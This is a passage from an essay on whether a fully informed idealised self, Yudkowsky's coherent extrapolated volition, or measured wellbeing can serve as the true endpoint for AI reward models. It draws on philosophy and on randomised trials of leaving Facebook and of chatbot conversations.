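In its simplest form, the proposal is that something is good for a person if they would want it for themselves with full information. This goes wrong even in easy cases. A tourist lost in Lisbon would benefit from a map, but a fully informed tourist knows every street and has no use for one. Imagining the tourist fully informed removes the need we were asking about, a mistake philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

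Peter Railton designed a version to avoid this in his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. This idealized A, whom Railton calls A+, also never errs in working out how to get what he wants. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. The tourist's A+ doesn't need a map but would want the lost tourist to look for one.

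Railton meant this as an account of what benefits a person, which may differ from what is morally right. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) explains that, in Railton's view, this kind of value depends on, and perhaps reduces to, natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. There could then be a truth about what is good for A that nobody ever discovers, just as there was a truth about whether encainide killed patients before anyone counted the deaths. Some philosophers, including Eden Lin, think an account of welfare can do without the idealised self.

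*Ideal Decisions* (2005) adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro* to such accounts. Is something in my interests because my ideal self would choose it, or would my ideal self choose it because it is in my interests?

The judgment of a fully informed self could be a surrogate or the final endpoint, depending on why the things it chooses are good for me. If my ideal self chooses them because they are already good for me, its judgment is a surrogate for whatever makes them good. It is a better surrogate than any real person's opinion, but we would still need to know what makes those things good and how to observe it. If they are good for me because my ideal self would choose them, its judgment is the final endpoint and can't be mistaken. But then nobody can defend one way of constructing an ideal self as more accurate than another. One blood-pressure monitor can be more accurate than another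 only because patients have a blood pressure whether or not anyone measures it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Railton wanted to define a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was looking for a goal that programmers could safely give to a superintelligent AI. He suggested that the AI predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". He intended this only as a starting point, since people might turn out to want the AI to replace the procedure.

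In Yudkowsky's introductory example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. If Fred got box A, he would wish he had chosen box B. We can easily check this volition by opening both boxes in front of Fred and seeing which he takes.

Other cases need more prediction. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to stop Steve from hurting people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so it leaves the murder out of his volition.

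Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can make such a prediction unreliable or hard to accept:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when a person might end up wanting any of several things.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept some conclusions and might find others incomprehensible.

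The proposal also depends on different people's volitions agreeing. Yudkowsky wanted to weigh how strong and consistent preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and consistent preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. He thought preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI might stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill their lives with them. Later in the same essay, he decided that these rules might make the starting procedure too hard to change, and that the procedure should include them only if they didn't.

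If people's volitions are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI is supposed to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. This is an advantage over the extra heartbeats in CAST, which stopped tracking patients' risk of death with no sign that they had done so. But the safeguard detects only disagreement and confusion, so it would miss a flawed procedure that led everyone confidently to the same bad conclusion.

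Yudkowsky also recognised that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criteria. He accepted this as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". Somebody would have to judge whether they had, so he discussed a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge would have present-day values. Yudkowsky pointed out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. Rejecting every outcome that shocked the judge would make present values the final endpoint, but a judge who ignored his shock might miss a real failure. Yudkowsky left open whether a safe design would need such a judge.

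He would allow programmers perhaps three attempts at a procedure. Trying many more and keeping the one whose results they liked would be gerrymandering, because the outcome would reflect the programmers' own preferences.

### Comparing lives from the inside

To advise someone on how to live, A+ has to know what each possible life would be like. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that no single mind could do this fairly. Some lives have to be lived to be appreciated, and living one can make a person unable to appreciate another. Someone who enters a monastery after twenty years of fame will not experience monastic life the way a monk who has known nothing else does.

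Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. The adviser has the right information but must evaluate it from another point of view, and remembering a monk's life alongside a celebrity's is unlike living either. Sobel also worried that the adviser might find ordinary life intolerably limited, as we might find our own lives after severe brain damage, and conclude that A would be better off dead.

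Former colostomy patients are a real but very limited version of Sobel's adviser, because they have lived both with and without a colostomy. If they had perfect memory, they would remember life with one accurately, but it would still be unclear whether to judge those memories by the standard they had with the colostomy or the one they had without it.

A defender could replace the single adviser with a parliament of possible selves, each of whom has lived one life. No member would need to forget anything, but none could compare their life with all the others, and the parliament would need a voting rule. A better reply is that an account of a person's good may leave some comparisons undecided. The word "bald" is useful even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Similarly, A+ might be certain that A should not drink bleach but have no definite opinion on whether A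 should become a monk.

This reply keeps the idea from being useless, but it limits what the ideal self can check. A reward model ranks almost every pair of answers, including pairs on which the ideal self would have no opinion.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul finds a related problem in ordinary decisions. She argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main real example is becoming a parent. She also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, when everyone who has already become one says they love it. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret because they now have vampires' preferences. Paul suggests that a person might choose such a life to discover what it is like, without claiming to know that they will prefer it.

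One objection to Paul is that people can learn from others. A couple who can't imagine being parents could read a large survey of parents' satisfaction. That would help them predict their own satisfaction, but they still wouldn't know how much weight to give to preferences they don't have yet. The woman with the AI housing assistant had the same difficulty when she came to love the city. If she had full information about both of her possible futures, she would know that she would be satisfied with either.

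### Whether the actual person has reason to listen

Connie Rosati argued in a 1995 paper, reviewed by Norlin (1995), that an adviser who could appreciate every life might be too different from the person to have any authority over them. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, someone without empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them, so the adviser's wish that she be gentler might mean nothing to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

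Railton's design partly answers this. A+ has to consider A's actual condition, so he could take her lack of empathy into account and recommend something that would matter to her, such as keeping her friends. But A+ would use emotional capacities she lacks to decide how much her friends' feelings should count.

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. Someone choosing between a life of close attention to others and one of determined insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no independent personality left to prefer one.

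Norlin replies that Rosati has found serious difficulties in imagining such a person but has not shown that one is impossible. He adds that whether real people would care about their adviser's wishes is an empirical question. He also notes that her arguments apply only to accounts that require knowing everything about one's options. She might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing.

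Norlin's more modest standard is easier to connect with an actual person. But what people can know and appreciate depends on their education and experience. If a friend spent a year learning to notice other people's feelings, she would have a different adviser under this standard. Anyone applying it to her would have to decide whether to consult the adviser she has now or the one she would have after that year.

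Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem with infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. If the AI considered each of them separately, their extrapolated volitions might not include a wish for what other people would call rescue. This was one of his reasons for starting with humanity as a whole. Doing so would let other people's volitions affect Margo's treatment, but it would not show that they were right about what was good for her.

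Yudkowsky claimed no moral authority for the result and thought that people who disagreed with it had no obligation to change their minds. He also thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere. He made exceptions for cases such as parents and children, and he thought a superintelligent AI would need different rules.

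### One person and two conclusions

Even if an ideal self had authority, a person might have more than one such self. Suppose Ines has been offered a research post overseas, but her elderly father, who lives nearby, is becoming frail. She is undecided when she hears two good arguments, neither of which contains a factual error. One is that caring for a parent is part of a life she could be proud of, and the other is that she will never do her best work unless she leaves.

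Represent her leaning by a number, with positive values for staying and negative values for leaving. Each argument has a strength of 2. She counts an argument in full unless it conflicts with her present leaning, in which case she counts half of it. If she hears the argument for staying first, then

after the first argument: 0 + 2 = 2

after the second argument: 2 − 1 = 1

and she decides to stay. If she hears the argument for leaving first, then

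after the first argument: 0 − 2 = −2

after the second argument: −2 + 1 = −1

and she decides to leave. She has heard the same arguments in both cases. Thinking it over again does not help, because if she reconsiders both arguments from where she now stands, she gets

Ines who stayed: 2 − 1 = 1

Ines who left: 1 − 2 = −1

so each version of her confirms her own conclusion. Each could even learn that a different order would have led her to the opposite decision and still think that she was lucky to hear the better argument first.

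If counting an argument at half strength is a bias, ideal reflection should remove it. The arguments then cancel out (2 − 2 = 0), and full information gives Ines no answer. But it may not be a bias. Perhaps the argument about her father taught her what matters to her, and she now rightly cares less about her career. People often describe moral growth this way. Whether the change is insight or distortion is a question about what Ines should value, which the facts about her father and the job do not answer.

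The same problem affects other choices about how to construct an idealised Ines. Designers might give her more empathy or more detachment, let her reflect alone or with others, and resolve conflicts in her values by favouring general principles or particular intuitions. They could ask Ines which kind of reflection she trusts, but she may be as undecided about that as she is about the job. They could ask an idealised Ines instead, but they would first have to choose how to idealise her, and she might well endorse whatever process shaped her views.

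If several ideal selves disagree, one could try to combine their opinions. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks whether idealised advisers could still rank the alternatives differently, and what to do if they can. His question is about a community of advisers and moral facts, but it also arises for one person's possible selves. Suppose Ines could also take her father with her, and three equally well-informed versions of her rank the options as follows.

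| Version of Ines | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leave alone | Take him along | Stay |
| B | Take him along | Stay | Leave alone |
| C | Stay | Leave alone | Take him along |

Two of the three versions of Ines prefer leaving alone to taking him along, two prefer taking him along to staying, and two prefer staying to leaving alone. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others. A different voting rule could settle the choice, but somebody would have to choose the rule, and the versions of Ines might disagree about that too.

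Defenders can reply that these examples exaggerate the disagreement. Reflection might converge if it lasted long enough, and my numbers for Ines do not show that real people reason as she does. Even if reflection never converged completely, her possible selves would agree about a great deal. None of them would want the employer to lie to her about the salary or her father to fall ill with nobody to call. Like the survival figures in the colostomy example, this limited agreement would rule out some bad outcomes but would not settle whether Ines should take the job.

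### Reflection that researchers can observe

Nobody has full information, but researchers can study people who know more or think more than usual. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. They also asked participants to choose between responses to a disease outbreak, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost.

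The order of the trolley cases and the wording of the disease problem affected the philosophers' judgments no less than those of the other academics. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider different versions of a case did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

This is good evidence against assuming that training and a little more thought will make order irrelevant. It is much weaker evidence that reflection would never converge, because the delay was short, the cases were artificial, and an order effect on a survey answer might disappear after a year of argument.

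Deliberative polls give people more help. Researchers recruit a representative sample, provide balanced briefing materials, and have people discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts. The researchers ask participants the same questions before and after. In *America in One Room*, held over a long weekend in September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States discussed immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. A control group of 844 answered the questions without attending.

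Some opinions changed a lot. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about 62 to 21 per cent. James Fishkin and colleagues, who analysed the results in 2021, found that the parties moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and that members of each party became less hostile towards the other.

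The control group makes it reasonable to attribute these changes to the event, although it can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of spending a weekend with polite strangers. The convergence is mildly encouraging for Yudkowsky's proposal. But everyone attended the same event and read the same briefing, so we don't know whether equally good materials in another order would have led them to the same conclusions. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to different orders. If the groups disagreed, at least some of their conclusions would depend on the order, but even groups that agreed could share a mistake.

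Comparing the participants' opinions before and after also does not show which were better. A study could test whether people had learned facts about immigration, because factual questions have correct answers. But the only reason to prefer their later opinions on policy is that they formed them under conditions we already consider good.

Simulating people with language models has the same limitation. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate each person. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Researchers could similarly predict how someone would answer after a deliberative poll and check the prediction against the person's answer on the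 last day. They could not check a prediction of the answer the person would give with full information, because the person never gives that answer.

### A counterfactual without a comparison group

Medicine also depends on outcomes that nobody observes, such as how a patient who took encainide would have fared on placebo, but investigators can estimate them from a comparison group. No comparison group exists for the judgment of a fully informed self. Researchers can randomly assign people to receive a correction, a briefing or a weekend of discussion, but they can't assign anyone to know everything relevant and reason without error. Waiting eventually lets investigators count the deaths from a slow disease, but it won't let anyone observe A+'s decision, because Ines will never become A+.

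Researchers can check how well they predict the effects of modest improvements. They could predict how a user would rate an answer after learning that one of its claims was false, then tell the user and compare the new rating with the prediction. If the predictions were right for thousands of users and many kinds of correction, they would deserve some trust for the next correction. Yudkowsky would call most of these corrections short distances. Relying on the same method for a person with unlimited imagination and complete knowledge would be like using trials that lowered blood pressure by 2 to 10 mm Hg to predict the effect of lowering it by 500.

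The ideal can still help developers choose between surrogates. If immediate ratings favour a false claim about a television and ratings after a correction do not, the corrected ratings are the better choice, since any plausible ideal self would know the truth about the television. The same reasoning favours showing raters the arguments on both sides and varying the order. If raters still reach opposite conclusions in different orders after time to reconsider, developers shouldn't treat the average as what people would want on reflection, since it can differ from both conclusions, as Ines's average of 0 does.

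## Wellbeing scores after leaving Facebook

Researchers can measure wellbeing by asking people how happy they are, but they have no way to interview a person's fully informed self. They can also compare the ratings of people who leave Facebook with those of people who stay, whereas approval of a psychiatric admission allows no such comparison group. Wellbeing could therefore in principle serve as the final endpoint that inferred rewards lack.

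In one experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, researchers recorded how much people used it, how much money they wanted for giving it up, and how they felt without it. Developers infer rewards from evidence like the first two measures. Both implied that people were better off with Facebook, but their wellbeing scores implied that they were slightly better off without it.

### Asking people how they feel

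Subjective wellbeing means people's own reports of how they feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. In surveys, people may rate their satisfaction with life as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10, or report how often in recent weeks they felt happy, depressed or anxious. In experience sampling, people report how they feel at the moment they receive a message, as did the dialysis patients who carried handheld computers.

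These instruments can give conflicting results. A new parent may report exhaustion in response to most prompts and still be very satisfied with life. Experience sampling depends less on memory, but it leaves out anything that matters to people without changing their mood. A life satisfaction question lets them consider such things, but the answer depends on what they compare their lives with. Anyone who makes wellbeing the final endpoint therefore has to choose an instrument first.

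### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They first asked people for the smallest payment they would accept to do this, and the median answer was about $100. The offer did not depend on the answer, so asking for too much could only lose someone a payment they would have accepted. The researchers then randomly chose some of the people who had asked for less than $102, paid them $102 to deactivate, and compared them with the rest of that group. The final comparison covered 1,637 people.

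Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their subjective wellbeing score rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers also sent short questions by text message during the four weeks. Those answers also suggested higher wellbeing, but the difference could have been due to chance.

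Most people went back to Facebook afterwards, but several weeks later they were using its mobile app about 22 per cent less than the control group. The payment they wanted for another four weeks away had fallen by up to 14 per cent.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users with help from Meta, which owns both platforms. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

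The researchers offered 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off Facebook for six weeks, and paid everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week. The trial therefore estimates the effect of staying off for the other five weeks. Because both groups were asked to stay off, everyone knew the study was about leaving social media, which made it less likely that one group would give more cheerful answers to please the researchers. Participants reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a scale from 0 ("never") to 4 ("all of the time").

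| Improvement, in standard deviations | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happier | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Less depressed | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Less anxious | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The Facebook result on the combined index is statistically secure. The Instagram result is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.016), but not after correcting for the 61 outcomes the researchers examined. The largest Instagram effect, 0.111, was among women aged 18 to 24, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

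All these effects are small, equivalent on average to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues compare them with a review of 419 trials, in which psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

The researchers also tracked phone use for about a quarter of participants. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved all of that time to other apps. The alternative was mostly TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and similar apps rather than a placebo, so the scores compare Facebook with its substitutes more than with life offline.

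Neither trial covers the people who would have found it hardest to leave. The four-week trial compared only people who would leave for less than $102, and the six-week trial enrolled only people who would leave for $25 a week. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the six-week trial.

Still, researchers can measure wellbeing in the same way in many trials, which is one of the properties that made deaths useful for testing surrogates. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated effects on wellbeing ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations, with a weighted average of 0.11. But all seven experiments tested much the same treatment. To learn whether time spent on an app is a good surrogate for wellbeing, researchers would need trials of many different changes to apps that measure effects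 on both time and wellbeing.

### Why use, price and mood disagree

Many of the people who needed $100 to leave Facebook must either not have known how it affected them or have cared about more than how they felt, or both.

People may not know how Facebook affects them. They may open it out of habit, or expect to miss it more than they do. Both use and price fell after four weeks away, as one would expect if people had learned that life without Facebook was better than they had feared. In that case, the price was a surrogate that wrongly implied that Facebook was good for them, as can be seen from the wellbeing scores.

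But the price fell by only 14 per cent, equivalent to a drop from $100 to $86. People who had discovered that they felt better without Facebook, and cared about nothing else, should have been willing to leave for free. Perhaps four weeks was too short for them to learn this. Or perhaps they wanted Facebook for reasons that a mood score doesn't measure, such as following the news or seeing a cousin's photographs. The people who left did know less about the news, and someone might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to be better informed.

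A third explanation is that the price depends on whether other people leave too. Both trials removed people individually while their friends stayed. A student whose classmates organise everything on Facebook might want a large payment to leave on their own, but be delighted if the whole class left together. Neither the price nor the wellbeing scores in these trials would reveal that preference.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by telling people the trial results and asking for their price again. If someone still wanted $86, ignorance of the average effect would not be the reason. Their answer would show that they wanted something besides feeling better, but not whether they were right to want it.

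### Choosing to be less happy

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people directly about such choices in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but allows six. Respondents said which job they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

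The two answers usually matched. When they differed, respondents tended to choose the higher salary even though they expected to be happier with the lower one. They were choosing against their own forecast, not discovering afterwards that it was wrong. Their expectations about purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain the choices that expected happiness did not.

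One objection is that the job offers were hypothetical. In a 2014 study, the same four economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just made a real and important decision, ranking the hospitals where they wanted to train. The trade-offs implied by the students' rankings differed substantially from those implied by their expected wellbeing. For example, a student might give prestige more weight when ranking hospitals than when predicting how happy they would be at each one. Life satisfaction matched the rankings more closely than day-to-day happiness did, so asking a broader question reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

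A defender of wellbeing can reply that people sometimes knowingly choose what is bad for them. On this view, the student who sacrifices happiness for prestige is making a mistake, and so is the colostomy patient who feels as well as other people but would give up years of life for normal bowel function. Philosophers who think a good life is just a pleasant one would agree. But this is an argument about what people ought to care about. The patients in CAST didn't need such an argument to care about dying, and many people would reject this one after hearing it.

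### What the numbers predict

Someone who accepts the argument still has to trust the scores. The strongest evidence for them is that they predict what people later do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of randomly sampled people over four decades. According to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, the data covered 34 years in Germany, 25 in the UK and 20 in Australia.

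People who gave low scores to their neighbourhoods, relationships or jobs were more likely to leave them later, and people who gave low scores to their health were more likely to end up in hospital. For example, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships*, people who rated their job satisfaction at 6 out of 7 had a 10 per cent probability of quitting. Kaiser and Oswald found that a single such score was a better predictor than a collection of socioeconomic factors. They do not know whether the results hold in poorer countries.

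This makes it very unlikely that people pick the numbers at random. It does not show that wellbeing scores should take priority over choices, since moving house, separating and quitting are choices too. Kaiser and Oswald found that scores and choices agree on average, but the two disagreed in the Facebook trial. Kaiser and Oswald's evidence also concerns differences among people, as the early evidence on extra heartbeats did, so a score that predicts who will leave a job could still be a poor measure of what a new treatment does for someone.

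### Reversing an average

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more technical objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). "Very happy" ranks above "pretty happy", but the answers don't show how far above. Researchers usually assume the steps between answers are equal. Suppose 100 people stay on Facebook, another 100 leave, and they answer as follows:

| Answer | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|
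| Not too happy | 20 | 10 |
| Pretty happy | 50 | 80 |
| Very happy | 30 | 10 |

If the three answers score 0, 1 and 2, then

stayed: (50 × 1 + 30 × 2) / 100 = 1.10

left: (80 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 1.00

and staying looks better. But if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is larger, so that the answers score 0, 1.5 and 2, then

stayed: (50 × 1.5 + 30 × 2) / 100 = 1.35

left: (80 × 1.5 + 10 × 2) / 100 = 1.40

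and leaving looks better, although everyone has given the same answers. The ranking changes once the middle answer scores more than about 1.33.

If leaving had only moved people upwards, no choice of spacing could reverse the ranking. Suppose the leavers had answered 10, 50 and 40 instead. Their average would be 1.30 with equal steps, and it would be higher than the stayers' with any spacing. Bond and Lang argue that the ranking could still reverse, because people who give the same answer can feel differently. If the 30 very happy stayers had a true average of 2.7, while the 40 very happy leavers averaged 2, the stayers' overall average would be 1.31 and the leavers' 1.30. Bond and Lang concluded that researchers can hardly ever rank groups by average happiness without making further assumptions.

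In their reply, *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik show that changing the spacing can reverse a result only if the treatment has different effects at different points on the scale, which researchers can check. The ranking could change in the first example because leaving Facebook reduced the number of people at both ends of the scale. A reversal also requires very uneven steps. In that example, the lower step has to be more than twice as large as the upper one. Kaiser and Vendrik argue from earlier research that people use such scales in a roughly even way, and that reversals that depend on hidden differences within an answer are highly speculative.

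Later work by Kaiser and Oswald found that the relationship between scores and leaving was close to a straight line, which is good evidence against wildly uneven steps between scores, but not proof. The line would also be straight if the relationship between feelings and scores were curved, and the relationship between feelings and willingness to quit were curved in a way that cancelled this out. Ruling this out would require a measure of feeling that did not depend on either scores or behaviour.

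The objection is more a reason to check each result than to dismiss wellbeing research. In the Facebook trials, a small average gain could combine gains for some people with losses for others. Before relying on the average, researchers can check whether leaving reduced the number of answers at both ends of the scale, as it did in the example.

### Waiting for the long run

The Facebook trials lasted weeks, but a claim that an AI system is good for people is about its effects over years. Waiting years for an answer makes several problems worse.

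First, people stop responding. In the six-week trial, 10 per cent of Facebook participants and 13 per cent of Instagram participants did not complete the final survey, and people who had left the platform for the full six weeks were about two percentage points more likely to complete it. Allcott and colleagues tested how much this difference could matter by assuming that the extra respondents were the happiest, and then that they were the unhappiest. The effect of leaving Facebook on the index stayed above zero in both cases, but the effect of leaving Instagram did not. An effect as small as either of these could easily disappear with losses like those in the English study of psychiatric patients, where about half had dropped out after a year.

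People may also change how they use the scale. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that scores are comparable only if each point means the same thing for different people and at different times. In a randomized trial, if everyone rates more harshly with age and scores five points lower after ten years, the difference between the groups is unaffected. But the comparison can mislead if the treatment itself changes how people use the scale. Someone who uses a chatbot that is always attentive might come to expect the same from friends and rate an ordinary evening with them lower than before, which would be a response shift caused by the system under test. Leaving Facebook could also change how people use the scale, if those who no longer see other people's holidays judge their own lives by an easier standard.

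Wellbeing also has many causes, most of them unrelated to any one system. In the six-week trial, the control group's scores were 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than at other times, a larger difference than the effect of leaving Facebook. Allcott and colleagues also tried the usual non-randomized methods, such as comparing heavy and light users or following the same people over time. The resulting estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. A developer would therefore learn very little about a chatbot's effect on wellbeing from finding that its frequent users were happier than others.

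A randomised trial can separate a small effect from everything else, but only if it is large enough. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a simple trial needs about

people in each group = 15.7 / d²

For d = 0.06, this is about 4,400 people in each group. If a single chatbot answer changed someone's wellbeing by 0.001 standard deviations, detecting the change would take about 15.7 million people in each group, and a reward model scores answers one at a time. Developers could instead train two chatbots with different reward models and randomly assign thousands of people to each. This trial could show which chatbot was better for people as a whole, but not which of its answers were responsible.

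A system may have changed by the time a trial's results are published. The six-week trial took place in 2020 and appeared as a working paper in April 2025. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook and Instagram had by then reduced political content in their feeds. They also cite a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which found that it worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook then had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users. That study appeared in 2022, too late to change the version of Facebook it described. An old result is useful for a new system only if something links the two, such as a shared feature that has had similar effects in several trials.

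### A month of conversation with AI

Researchers have begun to run similar trials with chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmest version's replies included jokes, expressions of emotion and interest in the user's life, while the coldest version's replies were formal and avoided any sign of a relationship.

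The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version each for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday over four weeks. In half the design, the conversations were about emotional and personal topics, and in the other half they were about UK policy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0 to 100) | +11 |
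| How engaging, twentieth session (0 to 100) | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (standard deviations) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

A developer who relied on first impressions would have strongly preferred the friendlier versions, and would still have preferred them by a smaller margin at the twentieth session. Over time, people liked the friendlier versions less and the colder ones more. They rated both kinds as equally helpful throughout. But people who had used a friendlier version wanted AI companionship more, and sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month. The researchers classified 23 per cent of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less.

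None of this measurably improved emotional or social health. The friendlier versions improved people's mood more right after a conversation, but that advantage shrank over the month. Sampling people's experience only at those moments would therefore have given more favourable results than the final questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing.

Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect on health, which is weaker than showing that there was none. The range for emotional health, −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, includes an effect as large as that of leaving Instagram (0.041), although the two trials used different questions. The chatbot trial was too small to rule out an effect of that size, which is a limitation if such effects matter for social media.

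The month-long trial also compared one kind of chatbot with another, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without any. The researchers followed another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them. Participants who discussed politics for a month had somewhat better emotional health than the single-conversation group, and those who discussed their feelings had about the same. Within the month-long trial, which was randomized, people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The people who discussed emotional topics had liked their conversations more at the start and came to rely on the AI more.

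In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots used personal information about the participant and others did not. In both groups, changes in how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, came mostly from repeated use. A rating from the first day is therefore an unreliable guide to a rating from the fifth, and neither measures how the person's life is going.

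Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to have one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent had followed it.

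Discussing a problem with GPT-4o lowered people's wellbeing for a time, and by the follow-up they were no better or worse off than the hobby group. Since the hobby group had also talked to GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues can say only that the advice added nothing to the effect of a casual conversation. Following advice looks like strong approval, so a developer might well treat it as evidence that the advice was good, even when the advice had no such added effect. However, people who received advice based on their personal details reported higher wellbeing than people who received more general advice, and followed their advice slightly more often.

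Two or three weeks may also be too soon to check, or wellbeing may be the wrong thing to measure. If GPT-4o persuaded someone to have a mole examined, they might feel no happier at the follow-up, and might feel worse while waiting for the result, even if the advice later saved their life.

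## Tests and values with no reference standard

If wellbeing is the wrong thing to measure, perhaps no observation can serve as the final endpoint for an inferred reward. Doctors sometimes face a similar problem when they have two tests for an infection but no reference standard, a measurement they can treat as correct when checking the others. Statisticians can still estimate how often each test is wrong from how often the two agree. Choices and ratings are also imperfect measurements of something nobody observes directly, so developers might hope to use the same method to estimate how often each is wrong.

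### Two tests and two populations

Researchers usually compare a new test with an older one. If they treat the older test as correct, they count each of the older test's mistakes against the new one. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to avoid this by giving both tests to everyone in two populations, one of which has a higher rate of the disease.

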